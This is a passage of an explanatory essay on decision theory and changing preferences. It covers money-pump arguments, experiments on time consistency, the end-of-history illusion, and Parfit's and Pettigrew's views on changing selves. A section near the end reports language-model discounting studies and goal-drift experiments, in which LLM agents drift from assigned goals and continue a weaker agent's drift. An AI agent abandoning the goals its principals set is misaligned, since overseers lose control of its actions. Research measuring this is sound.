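The two-stage game shows why independence follows. If an agent takes $3,000 over an 80 percent chance of $4,000 when that is the only choice it faces, then by separability it also takes the $3,000 when it reaches this choice in the game. The game as a whole therefore gives it a 25 percent chance of $3,000. A single choice between a 25 percent chance of $3,000 and a 20 percent chance of $4,000 offers the same odds, so by consequentialism the agent must choose the 25 percent chance of $3,000 there too. Anyone with the preferences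 that Kahneman and Tversky found must break one of the conditions, and which one depends on how they handle their change of mind.

| Chooser with these preferences | Result of the two-stage game | Condition broken |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 25% chance of $3,000, after planning to gamble | Consequentialism |
| Sophisticated | 25% chance of $3,000, as planned | Consequentialism |
| Resolute | 20% chance of $4,000, as planned | Separability |

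The sophisticated chooser never breaks a plan, so keeping one's plans does not by itself require maximising expected utility. But this consistency leaves the sophisticated chooser with a prospect that it valued at $750 at the outset, when its options included one that it valued at $800.

Independence does not quite imply expected utility either. *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (Hammond, 1992) describes an agent that always makes the best outcome as likely as possible and considers the second-best outcome only to break ties. This agent obeys independence, but no utility function can represent it, because no gain in the chance of the second-best outcome makes up for even a tiny loss in the chance of the best. Hammond excludes such agents with a fourth condition, that acceptable choices vary continuously with the probabilities.

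A hyperbolic discounter can maximise expected utility at each date and still abandon its plans, so maximising expected utility does not guarantee consistency over time either. Hammond's framework excludes such agents because he assumes that an agent's ranking of whole histories stays the same as it moves through the decision tree.

### Do past risks count?

Hammond considers separability "almost tautological", because an agent at a choice point faces only the rest of the tree. If the agent cares about keeping an earlier resolution, he argues, the description of each outcome should include whether it kept the resolution. He accepts that consequentialism becomes a tautology if we can describe outcomes however we like. This freedom also weakens his conclusion. If "$3,000 after a 75 percent risk of nothing" can count as a different outcome from "$3,000 with no risk", the choices that Kahneman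 and Tversky found no longer violate independence. The argument therefore needs some limit on which differences between outcomes a rational agent may care about.

The economist Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, replied that risks an agent has already borne can affect its later choices. At the second stage of the game, his agent still compares the two options as parts of the original gamble, including the 75 percent chance of nothing that it has survived. It made the same comparison at the outset, so it reaches the same answer and gambles as planned. In Schwarz's wine example, yesterday's glass is also gone, but it still affects whether you want one today.

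In Machina's best-known example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin points out that his mother prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again. If she ignored the first toss, she would have to agree, and do so again each time a child lost. Machina thinks she can reasonably tell Benjamin that he has had his chance.

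The mother cares about fairness, so Hammond could describe the outcome as "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss", which would let her maximise expected utility. It is harder to see why a past risk should matter in the game with money. People who take the sure $3,000 because they would hate to throw away a certain gain still have that reason at the second stage, whatever risks they ran earlier. Applied strictly, Machina's method also requires an agent to treat each new gamble as part of one large gamble that began with its first choice, so the agent must remember a growing number of possibilities that never happened.

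McClennen also rejects separability in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). His resolute agent plans to gamble and then does so, although it would take the $3,000 if the choice were new. Machina's agent acts the same way but prefers to gamble when the time comes.

McClennen's argument that resolve benefits both the earlier and the later self doesn't work in this game. At the second stage, the resolute agent has a gamble that it would value at $2,800 if the choice were new, while a sophisticated agent has $3,000. The later self would therefore have done better without the resolution, which is the better option only when judged from the outset.

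### Money pumps

Another way to criticise an agent's preferences is to show that someone could exploit them. In a money pump, an agent makes a series of choices that each suit its preferences, and ends up paying for something it could have kept for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives the example of an academic who is offered a full professorship at $5,000 a year. The academic prefers this to an associate professorship at $5,500, and prefers the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, because each time the extra prestige outweighs a small loss of pay. But they prefer the assistant post to the full professorship, because it pays so much more. The academic therefore pays the dean $20 to swap the full professorship for the assistant post, $20 to swap the assistant post for the associate post, and $20 to swap the associate post for the full professorship, and so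 spends $60 to get back the original offer.

If the academic knows that all three offers are coming, they can avoid this. They will see that accepting the second swap would lead them to accept the third, so they will stop after the first. Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The dean first offers to end the negotiations for $20 and leave the academic with the full professorship. If the academic refuses, the dean will offer the associate post for free, and if they refuse that too, the assistant post for free. The academic reasons backwards from the last offer.

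1. At the last offer, they would take the assistant post instead of keeping the full professorship.
2. At the second offer, they would therefore take the associate post, which they prefer to the assistant post.
3. Refusing to pay the $20 would thus leave them with the associate post. They prefer the full professorship even at a cost of $20, so they pay, although they could have kept it for free by refusing every offer.

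The agent that treats an 80 percent chance as 70 percent is vulnerable in a similar way. Suppose it owns a ticket for the two-stage game that entitles it to gamble at the second stage. A dealer will offer to exchange the gamble for $3,000 if the agent gets that far. The agent knows it would accept, so the ticket is worth only $750 to it. The dealer now says that for $10 he will not make the later offer. Without that offer, the ticket is worth $790 to the agent after the $10 payment, so the agent pays to prevent itself from accepting the exchange. It could have kept the gamble for free by turning the exchange down.

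Gustafsson uses such cases to argue that rational preferences must be complete and transitive and must obey independence. For continuity, he finds only an argument that comes close to a money pump. He holds that preferences are irrational if they would force an agent to act irrationally in even one possible situation, since being rational should not depend on luck. He doesn't claim that exploiters are common or that agents with better preferences do better in practice, so his conclusion doesn't show how much a long-lived agent is likely to lose because of its preferences.

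Maximising expected utility does not protect an agent from every loss in an endless series of trades. Suppose a dealer keeps offering a little more money, but takes it all back and charges a fee if the agent never stops accepting. The agent has no best time to stop, because accepting one more offer would always have earned it more. Whenever it stops, it therefore misses a sure gain. Gustafsson replies that an agent with foresight will at least avoid accepting every offer. For this reason, he doesn't count missing a sure gain as a sign of irrationality, only paying for what one could have kept for free.

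Critics mostly object to separability, which the book's main arguments depend on. The online essay *On Money-Pump Arguments* rejects the arguments on this ground, and the post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* compares separability to assuming that agents cannot remember. An agent that considers the whole decision tree and remembers its plan can refuse every trade that would complete a pump, even if its preferences are cyclic.

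Gustafsson has an answer to each way of doing this. If the agent acts against what it prefers at the time, it is irrational. If it changes its preferences to escape, that suggests the old ones were faulty. And if it dislikes being exploited, it is worrying about a sunk cost, since the free option is already gone. The last answer assumes that it is irrational to dislike exploitation for its own sake. Gustafsson acknowledges that this goes beyond a purely formal theory of choice, and anyone who rejects this assumption can resist his conclusion.

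### Options the agent cannot compare

The forum post *On The Independence Axiom* treats completeness as less controversial than independence. But an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid exploitation more easily than one that violates independence, because it can do so without acting against any of its preferences.

Suppose an agent owns a painting and could have a violin instead. It prefers neither, and adding or taking away $10 would not change that. This means it isn't indifferent, because if it considered the two equally good, an extra $10 would make it prefer one. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) find that cases like this need not make rational choice impossible. They suggest a problem arises only if the agent's ranking is really complete.

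Such an agent might swap the painting for the violin, then pay $10 to swap back. Neither trade goes against its preferences, but it has lost $10. It can prevent this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already passed up. Because it could have kept the painting for free, it refuses to pay $10 to get it back and keeps the violin. Unlike McClennen's resolute agent, it never has to choose something it likes less than an available alternative.

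Gustafsson objects that the agent has no reason to follow this rule when the second trade comes. It can no longer have the painting for free, and it doesn't prefer the violin to the painting with the bill. Bratman would reply that having a plan is itself some reason to keep to it, as in the case of Abraham and Isaac.

Gustafsson also describes a pump that would make a cautious agent pay. A dealer makes four offers to the owner of the painting, one after another, and accepting any of them ends the dealings:

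1. pay $10 and keep the painting
2. pay $20 and keep the painting
3. swap the painting for the violin
4. swap the painting for the violin and pay $10.

The owner can keep the painting for free by refusing all four offers, but a cautious owner pays $10 at the first. It might refuse the fourth offer or accept it, and accepting would leave it with the violin and a bill. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave it worse off than accepting, which gives it the violin alone, and could not lead to anything it prefers to the violin. So it accepts the third offer if it gets that far. At the second offer, it might either pay $20 or go on to get the violin. Refusing the first offer could therefore cost it $20 instead of $10, and could not lead to anything it prefers to paying $10.

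This caution is reasonable if the agent can't predict its own choices. But an agent that reliably follows the memory rule knows that, having refused the violin for free, it won't later pay $10 for it, so it can safely refuse all four offers. Gustafsson argues that this self-knowledge matters only if breaking the rule would be irrational, and separability implies that it wouldn't be. His case for completeness is therefore only as strong as the case for separability, and this agent can reject separability without ever going against its preferences.

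The rule restricts the agent's later choices. Once it has given up the painting, it has to refuse the painting with a $10 bill, while an agent that had always owned the violin could accept. So two agents with the same values and options may have to act differently because of their pasts. The list of options an agent has passed up also grows over a long life, and may rule out more and more of the choices that its values leave open. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proposes a choice rule that avoids exploitation, but one commenter objects that the rule merely settles all the gaps in the agent's preferences at the first step. An agent that picks one complete plan and never departs from it may look from the outside just like an agent with complete preferences. This would be a drawback for some proposed AI systems that rely on incomplete preferences to let people shut them down.

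An agent with a poor memory could instead trade only when it prefers the new item to the one it has, and so never lose the $10. But in a discussion of *Why Not Subagents*, a post about such agents, Thornley points out that they can miss gains. If the dealer offers the violin for the agent's painting, and then the painting plus $10 for the violin, a shortsighted agent refuses the first swap and never gets the $10.

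Hammond's theorem rules out incomplete preferences in a different way. *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond 2022) treats two options as equally good whenever the agent may choose either. The painting is then as good as the violin, and the violin is as good as the painting with a bill, but the agent prefers the painting without the bill. Its ranking is therefore not transitive, and it cannot meet all of Hammond's conditions. But a commenter on a 2026 online summary of Hammond's original paper (both titled *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*) notes that the theorem is about what an agent does. Even if an agent always acts as though it could compare everything, the theorem does not show that it should have a complete ranking in mind when it weighs its options.

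## Do time preferences and values stay fixed in practice?

A group's average impatience can stay almost the same from one year to the next while many of its members give different answers when asked the same questions again. Because of this, most people who abandon a plan about money don't fit the textbook picture of fixed preferences and a bias towards the present. Values also change, and people may underestimate how much theirs will, though the best-known evidence of this underestimation has a statistical flaw.

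### Three answers from each student

Halevy tested stationarity, time invariance and time consistency separately by questioning first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia in two rounds, four weeks apart. The students already came to a tutorial every week, so collecting a later payment did not require an extra trip.

Each student filled in lists of 12 choices. On every line of a list, they could have $100 at the earlier date or another sum a week later, which rose from $99 on the first line to $110 on the last. The line where a student first chose to wait shows how much they needed to be paid for waiting a week. Halevy found this amount for three cases:

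- a wait from week 0 to week 1, decided in week 0
- a wait from week 4 to week 5, decided in week 0
- a wait from week 4 to week 5, decided in week 4.

A student's preferences are stationary if the first two amounts match, time-invariant if the first and third match, and time-consistent if the second and third match.

The students also filled in similar lists for $10. Halevy paid most of them according to one of their $10 choices, and about four in each tutorial group according to one of their $100 choices. For the payments in weeks 4 and 5, a coin toss decided whether the student's earlier or later choice counted, so students had reason to take both seriously. But a student might have given the same answer twice just to avoid having a coin toss decide between two different ones. So Halevy ran a second experiment, with a gap of five weeks, in which students didn't know that they would choose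 again and only the later choice counted.

In the main experiment, 117 students gave usable answers in both rounds, and 59 did so in the second experiment. Since any two of the properties imply the third, a student can have all three, exactly one or none. The table shows the results for $100.

| Properties that hold | Main experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 41 | 22 |
| Only time invariance | 12 | 6 |
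| Only stationarity | 25 | 12 |
| Only time consistency | 15 | 3 |
| None | 24 | 16 |

By this count, 56 of the 117 students (48 percent) were time-consistent. The share rises to 60 percent if we ignore differences of one dollar, which is reasonable because a student who is indifferent on some line could tick either box. In the second experiment, the corresponding shares were 42 and 56 percent. Halevy concludes that at least half the students were consistent, that about three quarters of those had stationary preferences, and that about half of the inconsistent students did too. The last figure is the least secure, because it was 41 or 51 percent in the main experiment, depending on how we treat one-dollar differences, but under 40 percent in the second.

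A person with a present bias but otherwise fixed preferences might ask for $105 to wait a week starting today, only $102 to wait a week starting four weeks from now, and $105 again once those four weeks had passed. Only 3 of the 61 inconsistent students in the main experiment fit this pattern, as did 5 of 34 in the second. Far more of the inconsistent students asked for the same amount for both waits in week 0, then a different amount in week 4.

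An experimenter who had asked only the week 0 questions would have misjudged about a third of the students in the main experiment, classing the 25 with only stationary preferences as consistent and the 15 who were only time-consistent as inconsistent.

Halevy suggests that some students were short of cash on one of the two dates. In the main experiment, 25 students took the immediate $100 on every line of at least one list, and 21 of them had preferences that were not time-invariant. The 15 students who were only time-consistent may have doubted that they would be paid. For example, a student who expects to skip tutorials late in the term has a reason to take the earlier of two distant payments, and will still have that reason when the time comes. Halevy saw signs of such doubts in a 2009 experiment with $10 payments, which he describes in the supplement to *Time Consistency* (2015). Students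 in that experiment asked for less money to wait from week 4 to week 5 if they might already have seen classmates get paid.

Halevy's results show that present bias alone explains few of the broken plans in this experiment, but not that present bias is rare. Of the 61 inconsistent students, 37 became less patient when the payment was close, though this is not significantly more than half. Some of them may have had a present bias as well as a change in their finances. Careless answers would also make fixed preferences appear to change.

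### Choices about work

Choices about money may reveal little about how people discount what they care about. Someone who receives $100 today need not spend it today, and someone waiting for $110 may be able to borrow in the meantime. *Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013) therefore asked people to schedule unpleasant work, which they had to do themselves on the scheduled day.

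The participants, recruited at the University of California, Berkeley, transcribed blurry Greek letters and cleared rows in Tetris. In week 1, they divided these tasks between week 2 and week 3 at five different exchange rates. At one rate, for example, each task they did in week 2 saved them only half a task in week 3. In week 2, they divided the tasks again at the same rates, but now the earlier tasks were due that day. One of the divisions, chosen at random, then became binding. Everyone who finished the seven-week study received $100 at the end, so how they divided the tasks did not affect their pay.

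In week 1, the 80 people in the main analysis assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to week 2. When week 2 came, they assigned 24.1 tasks to it. Augenblick and colleagues model this difference with a simplified form of hyperbolic discounting, in which the present has a weight of 1 and a day k days away has a weight of βδᵏ. If β is 1, this is geometric discounting. If β is below 1, everything after the present loses the same extra fraction of its weight. They estimated β at 0.89 for work, so people treated a task as about 11 percent less of a burden if it was not due today. For money, the same people had a β of 0.97. In the choices with three-week delays, it was 0.99, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1. A person's β for work was almost unrelated to their β for money.

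In week 4, participants could choose to raise the probability that their advance schedule would be binding from 10 to 90 percent. When this was free, 47 of the 80 chose it, but about nine in ten turned it down at a price of 25 cents. Those who accepted it for free had earlier postponed an average of 3.6 tasks, compared with 0.9 for the others. This suggests that some of them foresaw their change of mind, as a sophisticated chooser would, but thought preventing it was worth very little.

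The experiment compares a plan with a later choice about the same two dates, so it tests time consistency directly. But nobody in week 1 divided work between that day and a later one, which would have been the counterpart to Halevy's first question. Without those choices, the experiment can't separate a stable present bias from a change in preferences between the two weeks. The choices about commitment help distinguish them, since someone who postpones work only because of an unexpectedly busy week has no obvious reason to want their next schedule to be binding.

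Halevy also objects that participants made their first schedule in a laboratory and revised it online, and that the two schedules had different chances of counting, which could itself have affected their choices. He notes that in a follow-up experiment with equal chances, the difference was significant only at high exchange rates. The 2015 journal version of *Working over Time* still concludes that people show considerably more present bias about work than about money, and most later experiments have found the same.

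More recent studies have looked at the role of risk and beliefs. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, first two days in advance and then when the work was imminent. Present bias was far greater when the choice was certain to take effect, so experiments that leave the outcome to chance may understate it. In another work experiment, the economist Matthew Gibson gave people information about their past choices. His results rule out present bias as the only cause of inconsistency, but they fit with people being too optimistic when they plan. Such optimism may also explain why so few people pay for commitment, since an optimist sees little need for it.

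### The same people a year later

Meier and Sprenger (2015), in *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, tested time invariance over a year at a Boston centre that helps people on low incomes with their tax returns. In 2007 and again in 2008, visitors made 22 choices between $50 later and a smaller sum sooner, and one in ten received the sum they had chosen in one of the 22.

The average answers barely changed. Using 1,446 sets of usable answers, Meier and Sprenger estimated β at 0.71 in 2007 and within 0.01 of that the next year. The monthly discount factor was 0.95 in both years. Their participants had a much stronger present bias about money than those in Berkeley. About 55 percent preferred $35 today to $50 in a month, but only about 40 percent preferred $35 in six months to $50 in seven.

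Individuals' answers were less stable. Of the people with usable answers, 203 took part in both years, and they made the same choice 73 percent of the time. Random answers would have matched about half the time. The correlation between a person's choices in the two years was 0.46, where 1 means identical choices and 0 means no relationship. It was 0.36 for the individual estimates of β and 0.25 for the monthly discount factor.

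Meier and Sprenger consider 0.46 high, because people's choices include a good deal of random error even within one session. If they are right, much of the apparent change comes from imprecise measurement, and the same may be true of Halevy's students. But they estimated the error as if everyone had the same preferences, so they probably counted some real differences between people as error. The 203 people were also older, better paid and more educated than those who took part only once, and may have had steadier preferences.

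Changes in income did not predict changes in people's answers, and neither did changes in employment, family size or the expected tax refund. We might have expected income to matter if patience depends on how much cash people have, as Halevy suggests, but a year's income is a poor guide to whether someone was short of money on the day they chose. Larger economic changes may matter more. Meier and Sprenger cite a study by Krupka and Stephens in which people gave less patient answers to hypothetical questions as inflation rose in the 1970s.

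Researchers disagree about whether an individual's time preferences are stable. *Measuring time and risk preferences* describes people's discount rates as "remarkably stable over time", while Wiegand, in *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*, found systematic variation within the same person over fairly short periods.

### How values change

People's values may change even if their discount rates, which describe when they want things, stay the same. Psychologists usually measure values by asking people how important they find things like security, success or pleasure. They distinguish between changes in a group's average and changes in its rank order, meaning which members care about something more than others do.

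Neither the average nor the rank order of people's ratings is enough to show whether individuals have kept their values. Suppose ten people rate the importance of tradition and do so again ten years later. If everyone's rating rises by one point, the average changes but the rank order stays the same, even though every person has changed. If five people's ratings rise by two points and the other five fall by two, the average stays the same but the rank order may be very different.

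The psychologist Taciano Milfont and colleagues followed almost 4,000 adults in New Zealand for three years and reported in 2016 that the rank order of their values was highly stable, though three years is short compared with an adult life. In studies published in 2009, Anat Bardi and colleagues found that when people came to care more about one value, they usually came to care more about similar values and less about opposing ones.

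### The "end of history" illusion

In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked whether people foresee such changes. In one study, 2,717 adults rated the importance of ten values. Half then answered as they thought they would have ten years earlier, and half as they thought they would ten years later. The researchers compared, for example, the change that 30-year-olds predicted with the change that 40-year-olds remembered, since both cover the years between 30 and 40. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older remembered. The gap was smaller among older participants but persisted among those over 50.

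The same was true of personality and of preferences such as favourite food or best friend. Quoidbach and colleagues call the effect an illusion because people seem to believe that they have finally become who they will always be. They also found that it can cost money, since people offered more for a concert in ten years by their current favourite band than for a concert next week by the band they had liked best ten years ago.

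The study of values compares predictions with memories, and the memories may be wrong. Jarrett (2013) wrote in *“The End of History Illusion” Illusion* that data on actual change would make the effect easier to believe. Quoidbach and colleagues made one such comparison, using a survey that had tested the personalities of 3,808 Americans twice, about nine years apart. On a scale where 1 means no change, the two tests scored 0.52. The comparison between people's current and remembered personalities scored 0.51, and the one between their current and predicted personalities scored 0.65. This suggests that people remembered about the right amount of change but predicted too little. However, the evidence concerns personality rather than values, and it comes from comparing different people who took different tests.

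The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a more damaging objection. He said the researchers made "a bad mistake" by measuring the size of each change and ignoring its direction. *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013), a post on a statistics blog, endorses his criticism. Suppose a woman rates security at 5 and knows that in ten years she is equally likely to rate it at 4 or 6. Her best single guess is 5, so she predicts no change, but her rating is certain to change by one point. By this method she seems to underestimate how much she will change, even though she knows the odds exactly.

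The study of preferences has a similar weakness. A man who is 60 percent sure of keeping each of five favourites will reasonably answer "the same" five times, even though he expects to change two of them. One follow-up study avoids this problem by asking 1,163 adults how much they had changed "as a person" over the past ten years or would change over the next ten, without asking how. Those looking ahead still expected less change than older people remembered. This supports the general claim, but the study relies on memory and doesn't measure values separately.

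A better test would compare people's predictions with what later happened to them. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’*, did this for life satisfaction, using 2,390 adults from the same American survey. Participants rated their lives from 0 to 10 and predicted their rating in ten years, then rated their lives again nine years later. Only 36 percent had expected too little change, while 38 percent were accurate and 26 percent had expected too much.

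Ratings changed by 0.97 points on average, compared with a prediction of 0.82, which seems to show the opposite. Quoidbach and colleagues took a similar result as support for the illusion, but these averages again ignore direction, so Ellenberg's objection applies to them too. When Busseri and Harris took direction into account, they found that people in their thirties to fifties expected too much improvement and people in their seventies too much decline. This shows that people can be wrong about their future selves without assuming that they will stay the same. It doesn't settle whether people foresee changes in what they care about, because satisfaction with life is not a value.

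### Language models

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026), language models answered a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. Their answers fit a hyperbolic discount rate (κ) of less than 0.005 per day, compared with about 0.013 for people. At these rates, a reward 100 days away keeps more than two thirds of its value for the models, but less than half for people. The results depended on whether the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, which increased the present bias of a model with 4 billion parameters but made one with 8 billion more patient.

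Rios-Sialer and colleagues also offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the small model they studied most closely, still chose the larger sum about half the time, mostly because of the order of the options. Only the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3 chose the smaller sum in at least 95 percent of cases. The smaller Claude models did so by following a simple rule that failed with later deadlines.

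A model's apparent patience can also depend on its instructions. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later rewards when the prompt told them to focus on the future. In *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026), models that reasoned before answering followed the axioms of expected utility more often than models that did not, but gave little weight to money losing value over time. None of these experiments tests whether a model would keep to a plan, which would require asking it to choose again later.

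Experiments on goal drift come closer to this by measuring whether an agent built on a language model keeps pursuing an assigned goal. The goal is an instruction, so following it doesn't show that the model cares about it for its own sake. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) tested agents by giving them a goal and then either exposing them to competing goals or having them first pursue a different goal as a means to the assigned one. Some runs were longer than 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that these models read and write. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly, but all the agents tended to drift more when the task required them to adapt over a long period and when the competing pressure was strong.

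*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes a later experiment with newer models, in which agents had to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund. They mostly kept to this goal, even under pressure to abandon it. The researchers then started them partway through the task, with a record of actions by a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal. Many continued in the same direction, although they had kept to the goal when the earlier actions were their own.

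## Is it irrational to let one's values change?

People's values change over the years, but measuring the change doesn't show whether they should resist it. Someone who expects to want different things later has to decide which wishes to act on now, and no discount function can settle that. As Bricker (1980) explains in *Prudence*, we judge how prudently a person has lived by that person's own idea of what is good, but their ideas of the good at different times may conflict radically.

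### The Russian nobleman

The best-known case comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He also makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks for it, and in middle age he does ask.

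If a person should act on the values they have at the time, the young man is right to sign and the middle-aged man is right to try to undo it. Each self may spend money and effort defeating the other. Another rule is to give equal weight to the values one holds at every age. The right choice is then the same at both ages, and it depends on how strongly, and perhaps for how long, he holds each set of values. A third rule is to act on whatever values there is most reason to hold. If the peasants' claim to the land is stronger than his family's, he should give it away however he feels at fifty.

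The wife must decide whether her husband can now release her from her promise. Normally, the person to whom we make a promise can release us from it. Parfit compares this to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and ignore any later order, but then orders a retreat. The troops should obey the later order. But the young man told his wife that his ideals were essential to him, and that if he lost them, she should think that he no longer existed. She may feel that only the young man could release her, and that he no longer exists.

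Parfit finds this natural because he thinks a person's identity over time consists of connections such as memories, intentions and traits of character, which can be stronger or weaker. When they become weak, we can speak of an earlier and a later self almost as if they were two people. *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) argues that this view might be far harder to live by than he allows. One difficulty is that the view also helps the older man, because if he is in effect someone else, the young man gave away another person's inheritance.

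### Do reasons last a lifetime?

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that reasons are timeless. If you will have a reason to speak Italian in Rome next month, you have a reason to learn some now, even if you don't feel like it. This seems to support taking your later values into account. But Nagel also considered someone who values sex, spontaneity, frequent risks and strong emotions, and who believes that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. Nagel allowed him two responses. He can treat both sets of values as preferences that give him reasons now, and take care not to ruin his chances of becoming respectable. Or, if he is sure enough that his future values are worthless, he can give them no weight.

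Parfit argues that it makes no sense to give present and future values equal weight when they rest on a judgement about what is worthwhile. The young man would have to give what he thinks contemptible the same weight as what he thinks justified. Expecting to grow wiser doesn't change this. If you know what you will come to think, and expect it to be better justified than your present view, you have in effect changed your mind already. People can also expect their judgement to get worse. Parfit remarks that many poets make worse and worse choices in successive editions of their selected poems.

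One could object that it is arrogant to assume that one's current values are the right ones. Parfit accepts that this doubt has some force, but he thinks it supports a broader conclusion than the objector intends. If my holding a value now is no evidence that it is correct, neither is my holding it at another time. I should then give equal weight to the values of everyone who is as likely to be right as I am, and no special weight to those of my past and future selves.

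A person's desires can change without any new judgement. Parfit imagines that he works for fifty years to save Venice and pays into a fund for its preservation. Then, with only a few years left to live, he becomes fascinated by something else and stops caring about the city. If his desires count equally whenever he has them, and count for more the longer they last, it would be irrational for him to stop paying, even though he no longer wants to continue and never will. Parfit also mentions that between the ages of 7 and 24 he wanted above all to be a poet. Few people would say that this gave him a strong reason to write poems later.

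Someone who gives equal weight to present and future desires will probably want to leave out past ones. But Parfit asks why it can't matter that a desire is not present, if it can matter that a desire is past. A natural reply is that someone will enjoy the satisfaction of a future desire, but not of a past one. This is a good reason to save for a pension, but it doesn't help the Russian, because his two selves disagree about who should own the land, and not only about what each of them would enjoy.

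### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Parfit thinks some values are less reasonable than others. He imagines a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care about any that will come on a future Tuesday. The man would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one in pain, and that Tuesday is just a name on a calendar. Parfit calls this attitude irrational because the fact that the agony will be on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

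This man has the same odd values every week of his life. The Russian's values change, but at each age he wants something that many sensible people want. We therefore can't show that a change of values is irrational by pointing to cases of irrational values.

The man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays also breaks his plans. He schedules an operation for a Tuesday, but when the day comes he cares about his pain as much as anyone and would rather wait until Wednesday. Parfit is criticizing something else, though. If the man gave Tuesdays no weight in his choices even on Tuesdays, his list of weights would stay the same for life, which is all that Lattimore and Hutter's condition requires. He would then go through with the operation as planned, even though it would hurt just as much.

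Parfit's other examples are closer to ordinary impatience. One man cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything after that, so he prefers three weeks of pain thirteen months from now to two weeks of pain eleven months from now. Parfit thinks this man's twelve-month cutoff is arbitrary, which makes his attitude harder to defend than the common bias towards the near future, in which concern declines gradually with distance.

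Followers of David Hume think a desire can be irrational only if it rests on a mistake about the facts. On their view, the man who ignores Tuesdays is strange but not irrational. They also can't tell the Russian to act on the values there is most reason to hold, since they don't think reason favours some basic values over others. He would have to follow his present values or find some compromise between his present and future values.

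### Averaging over selves

Pettigrew proposes such a compromise in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), where he suggests that each self should act on a weighted average of all the selves' utilities. The book grew out of his own long indecision about whether to adopt a child. He knew that becoming a parent might change how much he valued time with a child compared with time with friends. He proposes to treat himself as a collective of selves and to decide as a fair group would.

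Pettigrew averages the selves' utilities but not their beliefs. When a chairman decides for a group, the members can't complain that he relies on his best estimate of the facts, since they all want an accurate one, but they can complain if he considers only his own tastes. So for each way life might go, the chooser multiplies the utility of each self who would exist in that life by a weight and adds the results. The chooser then multiplies each total by the probability they now assign to that life, adds up these products for each option, and picks the option with the highest sum.

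Suppose that a woman is choosing between an adventurous career and a quiet one, and knows that her tastes will change.

| | Adventurous career | Quiet career |
|---|---|---|
| Present self's score | 10 | 4 |
| Later self's score | 2 | 9 |
| Average with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Average with equal weights | 6.0 | 6.5 |

The answer changes when the present self's weight passes 7/13, or about 0.54. It also depends on how sure she is that her tastes will change. If the chance is only even, and she will otherwise go on scoring adventure 10 and quiet 4, adventure is worth 8 and quiet 5.25 with equal weights.

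Acting only on present values means giving the present self a weight of 1 and every other self a weight of 0. Someone who wants all times to count equally gives every self the same weight. The two sides can therefore use the same weighting method and argue about the weights.

### How much should each self count?

We could weight each self by how long it lasts. If the woman will love adventure for ten more years and quiet for the following forty, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, and the quiet career wins 8.0 to 3.6. But this makes how long someone holds a value more important than whether the value is good, as in the case of Venice.

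Another approach gives each self more weight the more closely it is connected to the present one. Parfit argues that these connections are part of why we care about our own future, so it isn't irrational to care less about a future with fewer of them. He accepts that, on this view, we can't call a boy irrational for taking up smoking and hardly caring that it may kill him painfully fifty years later. Parfit thinks the boy instead acts wrongly, because we shouldn't do to our future selves what it would be wrong to do to other people.

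If a person uses such weights, whether they keep their plans depends on how their values change. Suppose that a woman judges each decade by the values she will hold in it, and weights that decade by the share of her present values that will survive until then. She loses half her values at 30 and a tenth of the values she then has every ten years after that, and each loss takes the same share of old and new values. At 20, her weights on her twenties, thirties, forties and fifties are 1, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.405. At 30, her weights on the last three are 1, 0.9 and 0.81. These are double the old weights, so by Lattimore and Hutter's condition she keeps her plan.

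Now suppose half her values are permanent and the other half are replaced every ten years. At any age, she gives the current decade a weight of 1 and every later decade a weight of 0.5. At 20 she weights her thirties and forties equally, but at 30 she gives her thirties twice the weight of her forties. She will spend more in her thirties than she planned at 20, like someone with a present bias.

If the woman choosing a career always gives a weight of 0.6 to whichever self is deciding, she is in the same position as the planner with two citizens. She chooses the adventurous career when young, but later the quiet one scores 7.0 to the adventurous one's 5.2, and she wants to switch. Fixing each self's weight for life would prevent the reversal, but the two selves may disagree about the weights as much as they do about the careers.

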